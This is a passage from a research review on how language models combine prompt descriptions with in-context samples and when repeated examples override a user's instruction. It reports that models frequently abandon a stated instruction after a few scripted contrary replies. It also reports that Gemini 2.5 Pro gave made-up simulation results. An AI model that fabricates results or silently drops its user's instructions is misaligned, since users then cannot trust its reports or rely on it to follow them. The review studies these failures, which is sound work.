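| OLMo 2 32B, c = 36 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-20b, c = 36 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

Both models moved towards the samples as the list grew, but the stated precision of the description made little difference. After four samples, OLMo gave the description a weight of 0.34, which would be right for a description worth about two samples, but this one was worth 36. Nguyen and colleagues see the same pattern that Gupta and colleagues found with coins, where the flips outweighed the stated bias. The results for precise descriptions fit that pattern, but OLMo gave the vague ones slightly too much weight.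 The fault therefore looks more like a failure to adjust the weight to the stated precision than a general preference for samples.

With four samples and reasoning enabled, Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, Gemma 4 31B and Haiku 5.5 followed the formula in 89 to 100 percent of individual replies where the weight was clear. Without reasoning, 77 percent of such replies from Opus 4.6 at c = 36 matched none of the five simple rules the researchers tried, which included copying the stated centre, averaging the samples and counting the description as one more sample.

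Reasoning at length doesn't guarantee that a model applies the formula. Olmo 3 7B Think, a small model that always reasons, averaged samples well without a description. With a c = 36 description and four samples, it repeated the stated centre in about half of its replies and followed the formula in a third. Its effective sample size was 6.2.

### A stated 10 percent chance that the description is wrong

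A fixed formula is not enough when the samples conflict with a false description, because the samples should also change how much the model trusts that description. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues added a warning to the c = 36 descriptions that the statement had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, in which case the mean was equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 999. They presented each task once with a relevant description and once with an irrelevant one, then averaged the two errors with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

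Suppose the stated centre is 510 and the only sample is 560. The sample fits the description well, so the probability that the description is right rises from 90 to 97 percent, and the ideal forecast is about 513. If the sample were 760 instead, which is very unlikely under the description, that probability would drop to about 1 percent and the ideal forecast would be about 757. A predictor that kept the probability at 90 percent after seeing 760 would forecast about 541, far from both the sample and the stated centre.

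The warning reduced the ideal effective sample size from 34.6 to 5.0. Nearly all of that 5.0 comes from revising trust, because a predictor that never revises it scores only 0.3. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 scored 5.0, GPT-6 Sol scored 4.8 and Haiku 5.5 scored 3.2. Without reasoning, Opus 4.6 scored 1.0 and GPT-6 Sol scored 0.9. These results are the study's best evidence on real conflicts, although they cover only three models.

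The result depended on the prompt saying what would be true if the description were wrong. In another version, the warning gave a 50 percent chance of error and said only that the mean would then be unknown. Even with reasoning, GPT-6 Sol mostly gave the two possibilities equal weight, whatever the samples showed. GPT-6 Sol's trust changed by 0.01 points for each percentage point of change in the ideal predictor's trust. When the prompt gave the range of 100 to 999, that figure rose to 0.96. Giving the range also raised the figure from 0.30 to 0.99 for Opus 4.6 and from 0.22 to 0.98 for Haiku 5.5.

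The models' failure to revise their trust is partly excusable because the correct revision depends on what would be true if the description were wrong, as it did for the die. At 50 percent reliability, the ideal effective sample size is 4.6, 5.7 or 13.4, depending on the range assumed for the unknown mean. Still, none of those assumptions justifies leaving trust unchanged. Ordinary prompts rarely include the chance that they are wrong, let alone what would be true in that case.

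### Descriptions in ordinary words

A small change of wording can matter more than the stated precision. With c = 1 and four samples, the ideal weight on the description is 0.20. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave it a weight of 0.02, almost ignoring it, when the sentence described a normal distribution. When the sentence said that the mean was "about" a number, "give or take" 60, the model gave the description a weight of 1.01 and almost ignored the samples.

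Reasoning only partly solves this. Nguyen and colleagues tested Haiku 5.5 with a sentence that called the number an earlier estimate with a given standard error, and 99 percent of the replies that contained reasoning were within 2 of the ideal forecast. When the sentence used "give or take" instead, 71 percent of the replies with reasoning repeated the stated number, and with a plus-or-minus sign 91 percent did. Neither of these two wordings defines a probability distribution, so departing from the formula isn't clearly a mistake. But with the plus-or-minus sign, the model gave the description a weight of 0.93 in the case where 0.20 was ideal, which left four observations with almost no influence.

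Another experiment used descriptions that stated constraints in words. In its scenario, a company sorts messages into folders A and B by a rule that depends on two of six properties, such as whether the message requests a payment. There are 60 possible rules, all equally likely. A specific note narrows them to two, and a broad note narrows them to 20. The prompt includes a few sorted messages, and the model gives the probability that each new message belongs in A.

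After two sorted messages, the specific note was worth 11.4 more sorted messages to an ideal reasoner, 9.9 to Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 to GPT-6 Sol, both with reasoning. The broad note is worth nothing on its own, because a quarter of the rules put any given message in A with or without the note. After two sorted messages, it was worth 1.4 more to the ideal reasoner and 1.3 more to each model.

In a further condition, the specific note had a 50 percent chance of being wrong, and the prompt stated that all 60 rules would then be equally likely. Among predictions for which revising trust in the note made a clear difference, 99 percent of Haiku's and 87 percent of GPT-6 Sol's were closer to the ideal than to a predictor with fixed trust when the models had four sorted messages. Without reasoning, the figure for GPT-6 Sol was 45 percent. Plain wording alone is therefore not the obstacle. The notes left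 a definite set of rules and the prompt specified what to expect if the note was wrong, whereas "give or take" leaves the size and shape of the uncertainty open.

This experiment also shows that effective sample size can be misleading. GPT-6 Sol without reasoning scored 13.5 for the specific note after two messages, above the ideal of 11.4, but its average squared error was 0.130, against 0.027 for the ideal. The score was high because the model learned so little from sorted messages alone that it would have needed many of them to make up for losing the note.

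### Updates that need more than a weighted average

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) conclude in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context. Much of the disagreement with the study above disappears when the results are split by whether the model used reasoning. In Filbry et al.'s ProteinWorld task, a model has to identify one of eight invented proteins from up to six experiments. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and the exact distribution of each protein's attributes. In a small example with four proteins, Gemma 4 31B without reasoning gave the two plausible candidates 64 and 36 percent, when the correct figures were 97 and 3. With reasoning, it got them exactly right. Gemma 4 31B's performance improved from poor to nearly ideal with reasoning in both studies.

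The remaining difference comes partly from the tasks. Nguyen and colleagues ask for a weighted average of two numbers, or of two such forecasts, which a model can work out in text. In the harder version of ProteinWorld, experiments depend on several hidden attributes through nonlinear functions, and the correct probabilities have no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but, without a tool to run one, reported made-up results. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a correct program, and its probabilities came close to the right ones.

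Filbry and colleagues' negative overall conclusion is also partly due to their choice of models. They include Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5-32B, older models that they could test only without reasoning.

The results also depend on how answers are scored. Nguyen and colleagues use the squared error of one number, while Filbry and colleagues compare whole distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the correct probability of each hypothesis and q is the model's. The divergence becomes very large when a model rules out a hypothesis that is still possible. In one hard example, Gemini invented a simulation and used it to give 85 percent to a protein whose correct probability was 26 percent. When the researchers told it to reason without simulating, it gave zero to two proteins with correct probabilities of 16 and 26 percent. The second answer is better by total variation distance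 (0.42 against 0.59) but far worse by the divergence (about 4.9 against 1.1), even after the researchers replace zeros with one in a million.

They chose this measure to discourage models from discarding a hypothesis too early. This fault might hardly show in a forecast of the next number.

Filbry and colleagues also used the game of 20 Questions, which has no outside standard, so they compared a model's beliefs about the hidden animal with beliefs computed from its own answers to separate prompts about each animal. A model's answers to separate prompts can be inconsistent for reasons other than faulty updating. In the researchers' own tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35 percent probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and, in another conversation, an 88 percent probability that it would not. Such contradictions were rare when the model answered both questions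 in one conversation. Some of the error in 20 Questions may therefore come from this inconsistency rather than from faulty updating.

Neither task pairs a false description with samples that contradict it. The distributions stated in ProteinWorld are always correct, so success there shows that a model can carry out an update when given full instructions, but not that it would notice if a stated distribution were wrong.

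### Leaving the update to a formula

If a language model weighs the description against the samples badly, a program can do the weighing instead. *LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) uses the model only to turn a description into a prior, then combines that prior with the data using Bayes' rule. For a coin, the model returns the two parameters of a Beta distribution. When Gemini 2.5 was told that the coin was fair, with the comment "I am quite confident in this belief", it returned 5 and 5. After eight heads and two tails, the updated distribution is Beta(13, 7), and the probability of heads on the next flip is 0.65.

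An advantage of this division of labour is that anyone can see and change the description's weight, which is ten imaginary flips, and that weight doesn't shrink as the list of flips gets longer. A description stating that nothing was known about the coin produced Beta(1, 1), and one describing a strong bias towards heads as "very certain" produced Beta(18, 2).

The procedure can't guarantee that ten flips is the right weight. Beta(5, 5) gives about a 20 percent chance that the coin's probability of heads is below 30 percent or above 70 percent, which is a lot of doubt for someone who is quite confident that the coin is fair. Huang checked that the priors had sensible shapes but didn't check whether they improved predictions, and noticed that repeating the same request gave slightly different numbers.

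A single Beta distribution also can't represent the possibility that the description is about a different coin. A mixture could, and the framework allows one. Given a description of the Old Faithful geyser, Gemini produced a prior with two peaks, at waiting times of 55 and 80 minutes, but both peaks came from the text. To guard against a wrong description, the model would have to add a component that the text doesn't mention, and Huang did not test whether it would.

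## Do models keep expecting outcomes that were named but never seen?

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would name the possible outcomes in the prompt, leave one out of the samples, and measure how much probability the model gives it on the next draw. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, left a label out of the worked examples and measured its probability, but the prompts apparently don't list the labels. Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, gave models a list of sixteen outcomes, eleven with a count of zero, but asked for the observed frequencies, so zero was the right answer for those eleven.

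### A label missing from the examples

Liu's prompts contain eight short descriptions of animals, each followed by a label, and then a new description for the model to label. In one task the labels are dog, cat, bird and fish. The table gives the model's probability for "dog" when the new description fits a dog.

| Base model | No examples | Examples with all four labels | Examples without "dog" |
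|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.000 | 0.327 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.002 | 0.563 | 0.345 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.820 | 0.409 |

Leaving out "dog" cut its probability to about a ninth in Pythia-1B and to half in Qwen3-8B. Liu concludes that models treat the labels they have seen as the only possible ones. The best support comes from nonsense labels. When the examples used foo, bar, vex, nit and orb, four models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2 percent on "dog".

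The table doesn't fit such a strong claim. Two of the three models still gave the missing label, "dog", more than a third of their probability, far more than they gave it with no examples. Seeing "cat", "bird" and "fish" in the label position apparently taught them that an animal's name belongs there. Samples can therefore raise the probability of an unseen outcome if it is of the same kind as the outcomes they show.

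Some drop in the probability of "dog" is reasonable. If the four labels are equally common, eight examples will leave out "dog" about one time in ten, so its absence is moderate evidence that it isn't an option. But the new description also suggests a dog, whereas nothing about the next roll of a die suggests a 5. A face that hasn't been rolled should therefore lose more of its probability than "dog" did.

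These are small base models. Liu also tested two instruction-tuned models on a two-label task in which all eight examples had one label and the correct answer was the other. With plain-text prompts, their accuracy was 52 to 87 points lower than with balanced examples. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in its normal chat format, the drop was only 18 points, so plain-text results may exaggerate the effect in a deployed chatbot. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) reports that leaving a label out of the examples has the same effect as specifying a narrower task, and that this effect is weaker when there are many labels.

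The idea that models learn from samples which answers are possible goes back at least to Min and colleagues. In one of their tests, they replaced the labels in the examples with random English words. Models that predicted the label directly from the input scored 5 to 16 percentage points lower with these words than with random labels from the correct set. However, accuracy is a poor measure of how much probability a model gives to a label missing from its examples. *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2022) found that GPT-2 classified news stories and questions best when its four examples covered exactly two labels, and did worse when they covered more. A model can also choose the right label from a fixed set while giving every label in the set almost no probability. In the first column of Liu's table, models with no examples gave the animals almost no probability but still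 ranked the right one first 80 to 95 percent of the time.

### Counts of zero

Pournemat and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini. Each prompt named several variables, listed the values each could take, and gave a count for every combination of values. In the main experiments, every combination had occurred at least once. An appendix uses real data on mushrooms, where three features form sixteen combinations and eleven of them never occur.

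When asked for maximum likelihood estimates, the models came within a total variation distance of 0.011 of the observed frequencies. Because the eleven missing combinations had an observed frequency of zero, the models can have given them at most about 1 percent in total, and three models gave them none. Add-one smoothing would have given them about 12 percent. But the question named maximum likelihood, which assigns zero to unseen outcomes, so the result shows only that models can report a zero when asked for one.

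In another task, which is closer to forecasting, models had to write a long list of new samples. The distances were larger, from 0.111 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.544 for Qwen2.5-7B. By the same argument, combinations with a count of zero can make up at most 11 percent of Llama-3.3-70B's list. The limit for Qwen2.5-7B is about 54 percent, which is too loose to be useful, and Pournemat and colleagues don't report which combinations the errors involved. The written reasoning of a small DeepSeek model suggests how models produce such lists. It describes repeating each combination "according to its count", which would leave out any combination with a count of zero.

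Sampling one answer per prompt doesn't help much either, because GPT-4.1-mini then rarely produced even the rare outcomes that did occur.

Prompts usually contain raw samples, not counts, and models have trouble counting. GPT-4.1-mini identified the most common of 54 outcomes 96 percent of the time when given counts, but only 28 percent of the time when given the 270 samples themselves. With a tool for running code, its accuracy on the samples rose to 97 percent. A model that can't tell which outcome is most common may also fail to notice that one is missing. It might then keep expecting that outcome because it miscounted, which would look the same as cautious reasoning.

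### Faces that never came up

Gupta and colleagues' dice experiments are closer to the running example, though their prompts don't list the faces. Extra rolls improved the forecasts, as extra flips did for coins, and helped base models more than instruction-tuned ones.

The appendix reports total variation distances, not the probabilities of individual faces. But if a die always lands on 3, the prompt shows only 3s, and the distance from the true distribution equals the total probability the model gives the other five faces. The distances generally shrink as rolls are added, so the unrolled faces presumably lose probability, though Gupta and colleagues don't state how quickly.

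In coin-flip experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, each flip counted for 0.88 of its previous weight after every new flip. Suppose the model forecasts dice in the same way, starting from one imaginary roll per face. If it then sees sixty rolls, all from 1 to 4, the imaginary rolls of 5 and 6 fade and no real ones replace them. Those two faces would end up with a combined probability of about 0.01 percent, compared with 3 percent if nothing faded. Such a model would treat a missing face as almost impossible long before the evidence justified it. This assumes that its knowledge of the six faces fades like a roll, which may not be true, because the list of faces stays in the prompt.

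### Small networks that never reach zero

Networks can learn to keep some probability on unseen outcomes. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of the next symbol depends on the current one. Each sequence had its own randomly drawn probabilities, which the network had to estimate as it went along. The ideal forecast again adds a constant, β, to each count, but counts only the symbols that followed earlier appearances of the current one. If the current symbol is 0 and all ten earlier 0s were followed by another 0, the forecast with β = 1 still gives a 1 a probability of 1/12, or about 8 percent.

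A one-layer Mamba, a type of network that carries forward a running summary of the text, matched this rule closely. A two-layer Transformer matched it less precisely, and a one-layer Transformer failed. Bondaschi and colleagues also prove that a simplified Mamba can compute the rule exactly. Its running summary stores the counts, and the parts of the network that don't depend on the counts add β to every outcome. A Transformer can get the same effect from the token that marks the start of the text, which, according to *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), can add a fixed amount to the forecast whatever the sequence contains, as though each outcome had occurred a few extra times.

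*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes two predictors a network could learn for balls drawn from an urn. One adds 1 to each colour's count. The other averages over the particular urns seen in training, weighting each by how well it explains the draws so far. With the second predictor, a colour that hasn't appeared keeps whatever probability the best-fitting urns give it, so how fast that probability falls depends on the training data.

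In all these cases, the set of possible outcomes is stored in the weights. The networks saw both symbols in training, so the prompt didn't have to state that a 1 was possible. *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* (2025) found something similar in a larger model, Llama 3 8B, after training it to sort questions into six categories. The model reached considerable accuracy even when the correct category was missing from all four examples in the prompt.

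One of the Markov experiments includes something like a description, a special symbol that marks when the probabilities are redrawn. The trained Mamba discarded its counts whenever that symbol appeared, so an outcome that the earlier samples had made improbable became likely again. The symbol was always accurate in training, whereas the descriptions in most prompts are not guaranteed to be.

### A list of possible rules in the prompt

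*In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance* (Lin, Bharti and Lee, 2025) puts the description in the prompt. Each prompt starts with a list of rules that each assign a 0 or a 1 to every possible input. One of those rules generates the examples that follow, and the network predicts the output for a new input.

Such a list can narrow the possibilities quickly. With six inputs there are 64 possible rules. If all 64 are equally likely, an example gives the network no information about the outputs for the other five inputs. If the prompt lists only eight rules, each example on a new input eliminates about half of the wrong ones, so three examples typically leave one or two candidates. These determine most of the remaining outputs. After three examples, Lin and colleagues' Transformers were right about 95 percent of the time with the list and 80 percent without it.

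Some of the correct predictions must have been outputs that the examples never showed. If the rules are a random selection from all the possible ones, roughly one prompt in ten calls for an output that none of its three examples had, so a network that only repeated outputs it had seen in the examples would be right at most about 90 percent of the time. Both outputs had appeared in training, so the network didn't need the list to learn that they existed, but it could use the list to predict when the unseen one would occur. This is indirect evidence, from small specialised networks, that a description in the prompt can help a network predict an outcome missing from the samples.

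The networks could also name the rule behind a set of examples when given a list they hadn't been trained on. They were almost always right if the list combined familiar rules, and right 80 to 90 percent of the time if every rule on it was new.

Lin and colleagues always drew the true rule from the list, so their results don't show what happens when it isn't there. Enough examples would eventually eliminate every rule listed, yet the network would still produce a 0 or a 1. The regression networks of Nguyen and colleagues, trained only on correct descriptions, kept relying on a wrong one after the samples had contradicted it. Lin and colleagues' networks were also trained only on correct descriptions and might well do the same.

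### A sample that the description rules out

If the prompt says a die has faces numbered 1 to 6, a single 7 among the rolls should be stronger evidence against that description than many rolls with no 5 or 6, even allowing for recording errors.

Suppose recording errors produce a 7 once in 1,000 rolls, and the alternative to the list is a fair eight-faced die. A 7 is then 125 times as probable under the alternative (1/8 divided by 1/1,000), and a second 7 multiplies the odds by another 125 if the errors are independent. It would take about 46 rolls without a 5 or a 6 to favor a die with only faces 1 to 4 as strongly as one 7 favors the eight-faced die, if both the six-faced and the four-faced die may be loaded in any way.

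Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give a more general reason why some samples count for so much, which is that an example is informative to the extent that rival explanations predict something else. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "country to capital" and "country to largest city", but "Australia → Sydney" rules out the first. In an experiment on matching countries with sports, Qwen3-235B reached 60 percent accuracy with eight examples that identified the rule and 20 percent with eight that left it ambiguous.

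Their theory puts this in a formula. With N examples, the error is at most roughly

β exp(−αN + c)

where α is the evidence that each example provides against the closest rival task, c is the pull of a misleading instruction, and β covers everything that doesn't change with N (it is unrelated to the smoothing constant above). If the instruction is the same throughout, c is fixed and enough examples will overcome it. If every example comes with a different misleading instruction, c grows as well, and more examples may not help. Nor can they help with a task that had a prior probability of zero.

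To test this, Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B three-digit additions with the wrong operator, writing "×" where the answer was the sum. At first, each added example changed the probabilities of the correct digits a lot, but the changes shrank with more examples. When the sign varied at random between ×, / and −, the changes stayed large and irregular even with up to 50 examples. The size of these changes measures how steady the forecast is, not whether it is right. Still, the probabilities took many examples to stabilize, although a single one is enough to show that "×" doesn't mean multiplication in this prompt.

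A sample's position in the prompt can matter as much as what it shows. When all of Liu's examples were labelled "cat", accuracy on dogs was 0 percent. Changing the last example to a correctly labelled dog raised it to 100 percent, but making the same change to the first example had no effect. An ideal reasoner would treat either example as equally good evidence that "dog" is a possible label. The model may therefore respond to a decisive sample more because it is recent than because of what it disproves.

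A description can also rule out outcomes before any samples are given, and base models handled this poorly. Gupta and colleagues told models that a die lands on a given face a stated percentage of the time. When that percentage is 100, any probability a model doesn't assign to that face goes to the five excluded faces. The base models were most accurate at stated biases of 50 to 60 percent and struggled more at higher ones, so they evidently didn't treat the excluded faces as impossible.

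### An experiment that would separate the three responses

Suppose a prompt says that a machine prints one of six words at a time, then gives a complete log of its output in which two of the words never appear. The prompt ends just before the next word. If the other four words appear equally often and are well mixed, the combined probability of the two missing words should depend on the length of the log as follows.

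| What the model does | No samples | 4 samples | 20 samples | 60 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the observed frequencies | no forecast | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adds one to each count | 33% | 20% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| Adds one, but old samples fade (factor 0.88) | 33% | 17% | 1.9% | 0.01% |
| Treats all six words as equally likely | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Sixty samples are enough to distinguish gradual smoothing from fading, but four are too few. The baseline is the prompt with no samples, where the model should give the six words roughly equal probabilities.

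The words should be meaningless, because a model could otherwise fill in the missing outcomes from its training. It has learned that a die has six faces, and it may supply a 5 that is missing from a series of digits. Ordinary words have associations too. Pournemat and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at picking the most common outcome changed sharply with the kind of label, such as fruits or car brands, although the frequencies stayed the same. Liu's nonsense words are convenient because each is a single token in every model tested. The two missing words should change from run to run, so that a preference for one of them averages out.

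The test needs at least two control prompts. One has the same log but no list, to measure how much probability the model gives the missing words without a description. The other includes a statement that the machine never prints the missing words. This second control is needed because models tend to repeat words already in the prompt. If a missing word gets as much probability when the prompt excludes it as when the prompt lists it, the model is only repeating it.

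The researcher should record the raw probability of each of the six words, without renormalising, and separately report the total probability of all other words, which Dixon calls "unexpressed mass". With reasoning enabled, the researcher would have to ask the model for the whole distribution or count its answers over many runs. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a 1 percent outcome at least once.

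A last set of prompts would replace one sample, at either the start or the end of the log, with a seventh word that isn't on the list. If the model is reasoning about the machine, the seventh word should make other unlisted words more likely in both positions. If it makes them more likely only when it comes at the end, the model is responding to recency.

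## When do examples override a rule or an instruction?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to translate every question into Russian, but the transcript shows 43 questions, each followed by a French translation, and the user never objects. If the model translates the next question into French too, it may have failed to follow the instruction. It may also have inferred, not unreasonably, that the user wanted French all along or has stopped caring which language it uses. An instruction can't be false, but examples may be evidence that it no longer applies.

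*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested 13 models on conversations like this. The user's first message gave an instruction for the whole conversation. In the next 1 to 50 turns, scripted assistant replies always did something else, and then the model answered a final question. In five conditions, the instruction was to answer every question with a fixed phrase. For example, the user asked for "USA" and every scripted reply was "EU". In eight others, the scripted replies were free text: translations, code, answers in a casual or formal style, and answers that mention liking or disliking being helpful. The study used 35 sets of questions for each combination of model, condition and number of turns.

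### Up to fifty contrary turns

The table gives the share of final replies that obeyed the instruction, averaged over the twelve turn counts tested. It also gives the smallest turn count at which that share was 50 percent or lower.

| Model (without reasoning) | Fixed phrase: obeyed | Turns to reach 50% | Free text: obeyed | Turns to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
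| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
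| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
| Mean | 27% | | 43% | |

With fixed phrases, obedience had dropped to 50 percent or lower in nine of the thirteen models by the third scripted turn. Llama 3.3 70B still obeyed 95 percent of the time after fifty turns. Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation for this, since other models of similar size and ability did far worse. Scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and on IFBench, a test of instruction-following, did not predict obedience with fixed phrases. With free text, the correlation between obedience and IFBench scores was 0.55, just short of statistical significance.

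Post-training made some difference. A version of OLMo 3.1 32B that had only learned to imitate good answers obeyed 4 percent of the time with both fixed phrases and free text. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers raised this to 11 percent with fixed phrases and 22 percent with free text, and a final stage of reinforcement learning brought no further increase.

Four models were already at or below 50 percent after one scripted turn, but the experiment has no run with zero scripted turns, so it's unclear how much of that failure the turn caused. This hardly matters for "USA", which any of these models would presumably say if asked. It matters more for an instruction to answer every question with "The earth is flat", which a model might refuse even without examples.

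### Instructions that agree with a model's training

The other fixed phrases came in opposed pairs. In one condition, the instruction was to say "I love being helpful" and the scripted replies were "I hate being helpful"; in another, the phrases were swapped. The second pair stated that the earth is round or flat, and was swapped in the same way. Models followed the instruction more often when the required phrase was friendly (32 percent, compared with 18) or true (33 percent, compared with 23).

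Most of the difference came from a few models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87 percent of the time when it agreed with the model's trained values or knowledge and 6 percent of the time when it didn't, a gap of 81 points. The gap was 28 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 for GPT-5.2. It was no more than 3 points for seven other models, nearly all of which followed the instruction almost always or almost never.

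Camassa and Shiller conclude that trained values affect how firmly a model holds to an instruction. The swapped design makes this hard to establish, because whenever the instruction is disagreeable, the scripted phrase is agreeable. A model that ignored both the instruction and the examples and always gave the true or friendly sentence would score 100 percent in one case and 0 in the other. Opus's scores of 87 and 6 are not far from those. A run without scripted turns would show how much of the gap is due to reluctance to say the disagreeable sentence.

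The effect also mostly disappears in free text. When the instruction was to express a liking or dislike of being helpful in each answer, Opus's gap was 1 point. GPT-5.2 obeyed the agreeable version 48 points more often, while Kimi K2 obeyed it 51 points less often.

### One repeated phrase or varied text

Free-text replies differ from fixed phrases in at least two ways. They require the model to engage with the question, and they vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller designed two further tasks to separate these differences. In one, the model had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", which requires reading the question, while the scripted replies all said "economics". In the other, it had to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about a random animal, while the scripted replies were about geography, or the reverse.

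| Task | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| One-word classification | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Animal facts, after geography | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Geography facts, after animals | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Original free-text tasks | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Gemma and GPT-5.2 followed the instruction about as often with classification as with fixed phrases, and at least as often with random facts as with the original free-text tasks. Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied output protects an instruction and that engagement with the question doesn't. Llama 3.3's results contradict this conclusion. Camassa and Shiller describe the model as near the ceiling on both new tasks, but their table shows that it followed the instruction far less often with random facts than with a fixed phrase. The facts were also longer than the classifications, so length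 could explain the result in the other two models. Testing single-word replies that change from turn to turn would help separate the effects of length and variety.

### A failure to obey or a reasonable inference?

The case for inference rests on the user's silence. The scripted replies show only how the assistant behaved, but a user who keeps asking questions after dozens of French translations probably doesn't mind them. Suppose the chance that the user wrote "Russian" by mistake starts at 1 percent, and a user who wants Russian would object to one French reply in five. Each French reply that passes without objection then multiplies the odds of a mistake by 1/0.8, or 1.25. A mistake becomes the more likely explanation after 21 replies, and its probability is about 99 percent after 43.

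Switching after three replies is much harder to justify. Under the same starting assumption, it would make sense only if the user objected to nearly four in five wrong replies. With fixed phrases, most models switched after three replies or fewer.

The effect of format also counts against the idea that models infer what the user wants. Fifty replies in French are as clear a sign that the assistant isn't translating into Russian as fifty replies of "EU" are that it isn't saying "USA". If models were inferring what the user wants, the two sets of replies should have similar effects. Their effects differ, which fits better with a tendency to copy repeated tokens. The next section describes the circuits behind this tendency.

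Reasoning made the two models tested much more likely to follow the instruction, even though it should also help a model notice if an instruction has lapsed. Hermes-4's rate of following the instruction rose from 2 to 68 percent with fixed phrases and from 4 to 60 percent with free text. GPT-5.2's rose from 57 to 92 percent with free text and from 17 to 64 percent with fixed phrases, although the paper's main table gives its fixed-phrase score without reasoning as 10 percent. These models therefore avoided much of the pattern-following seen in their immediate answers when they considered the conflict. Even with reasoning, Hermes-4 fell to 50 percent after 31 turns with fixed phrases and after 22 turns with free text. Delays that long are at least compatible with a sensible inference about what the user wants.

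Three published examples of Hermes-4's reasoning show how differently it can reach the same behaviour:

- In the Russian and French conversation, after 43 turns, it decided that the user had probably made a mistake in the instruction and intended French.
- Told to say "I hate being helpful" after eight turns of the opposite, it reasoned that the assistant must be programmed to respond positively, and continued the pattern.
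- Told to say "USA" after eight turns of "EU", it concluded that the response should be "USA" and then wrote "EU".

The first is an inference about the user, the second is a mistaken inference about the assistant's own abilities, and the third is a plain failure to obey. Camassa and Shiller chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each kind is.

A more direct test is to tell the model that the replies were scripted. Scripted replies carry no information about what the user wants, so a model that had followed them only as evidence should return to the instruction. In an appendix, Camassa and Shiller describe such a test with "USA" and "EU" on six models. They told each model in the user's message that the assistant's outputs would be forced for a while, that this would stop at some point, and that it should take care to follow the instruction.

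Obedience rose from 14 to 54 percent in Gemma-3 12B, from 8 to 35 percent in Gemma-3 27B, and from 73 to 90 percent in GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 8 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100 to 52 percent. The average gain of 8 points was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2's high starting point suggests that reasoning was turned on in its runs.

The inference reading predicts these gains, but the message also repeated the instruction, so it may have worked as a reminder. Five of the six models still obeyed only about half the time or less, even though nothing in the conversation gave them a reason to say "EU", so that part of the effect is a failure to obey. Camassa and Shiller attribute Llama's drop to noise from small samples, but it seems too large for that, since the average pools 15 trials at each of several conversation lengths. The message may instead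 have made the unwanted phrase more likely by naming it alongside the wanted one.

Models also behaved differently when the researchers asked them, just before the final question, to predict whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. The rate at which GPT-5.2 followed the instruction rose from 10 to 33 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 41 to 14 percent. Llama 3.3 followed the instruction 93 percent of the time but predicted that it would only 14 percent of the time. Shifts this large suggest two competing tendencies of similar strength more than a settled view of what the user wants, although a model could also take the request for a prediction as a hint.

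Distance may also explain part of the effect. The instruction always came first, so each added turn strengthened the pattern and moved the instruction further from the final question. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions, keeping the text fixed and varying only how it was delivered. When a user's instruction and a saved note were in separate messages, Qwen 3 models followed the earlier one in 25 to 48 percent of the replies that followed one of the two. These models therefore leaned towards the later message even though each instruction appeared only once and there was no repeated pattern.

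When both instructions were in the same message, however, models followed the first one 72 to 95 percent of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss models also mostly kept to an operator's instruction placed at the very start. Camassa and Shiller could have separated the effect of distance from that of repetition by restating the instruction just before the final question.

A model's reply could also note that the user may have changed their mind. Laddha and colleagues searched for replies that flagged or hedged the conflict between two instructions, and found them in at most 2.92 percent of the cases where a model followed one of the two. Replies rarely include a question about which instruction the user wants, whatever led the model to follow one.

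On balance, the results with fixed phrases look mostly like failures to obey. Inference is a more convincing explanation for free text after dozens of turns, especially with reasoning enabled.

### One sentence after a redefinition

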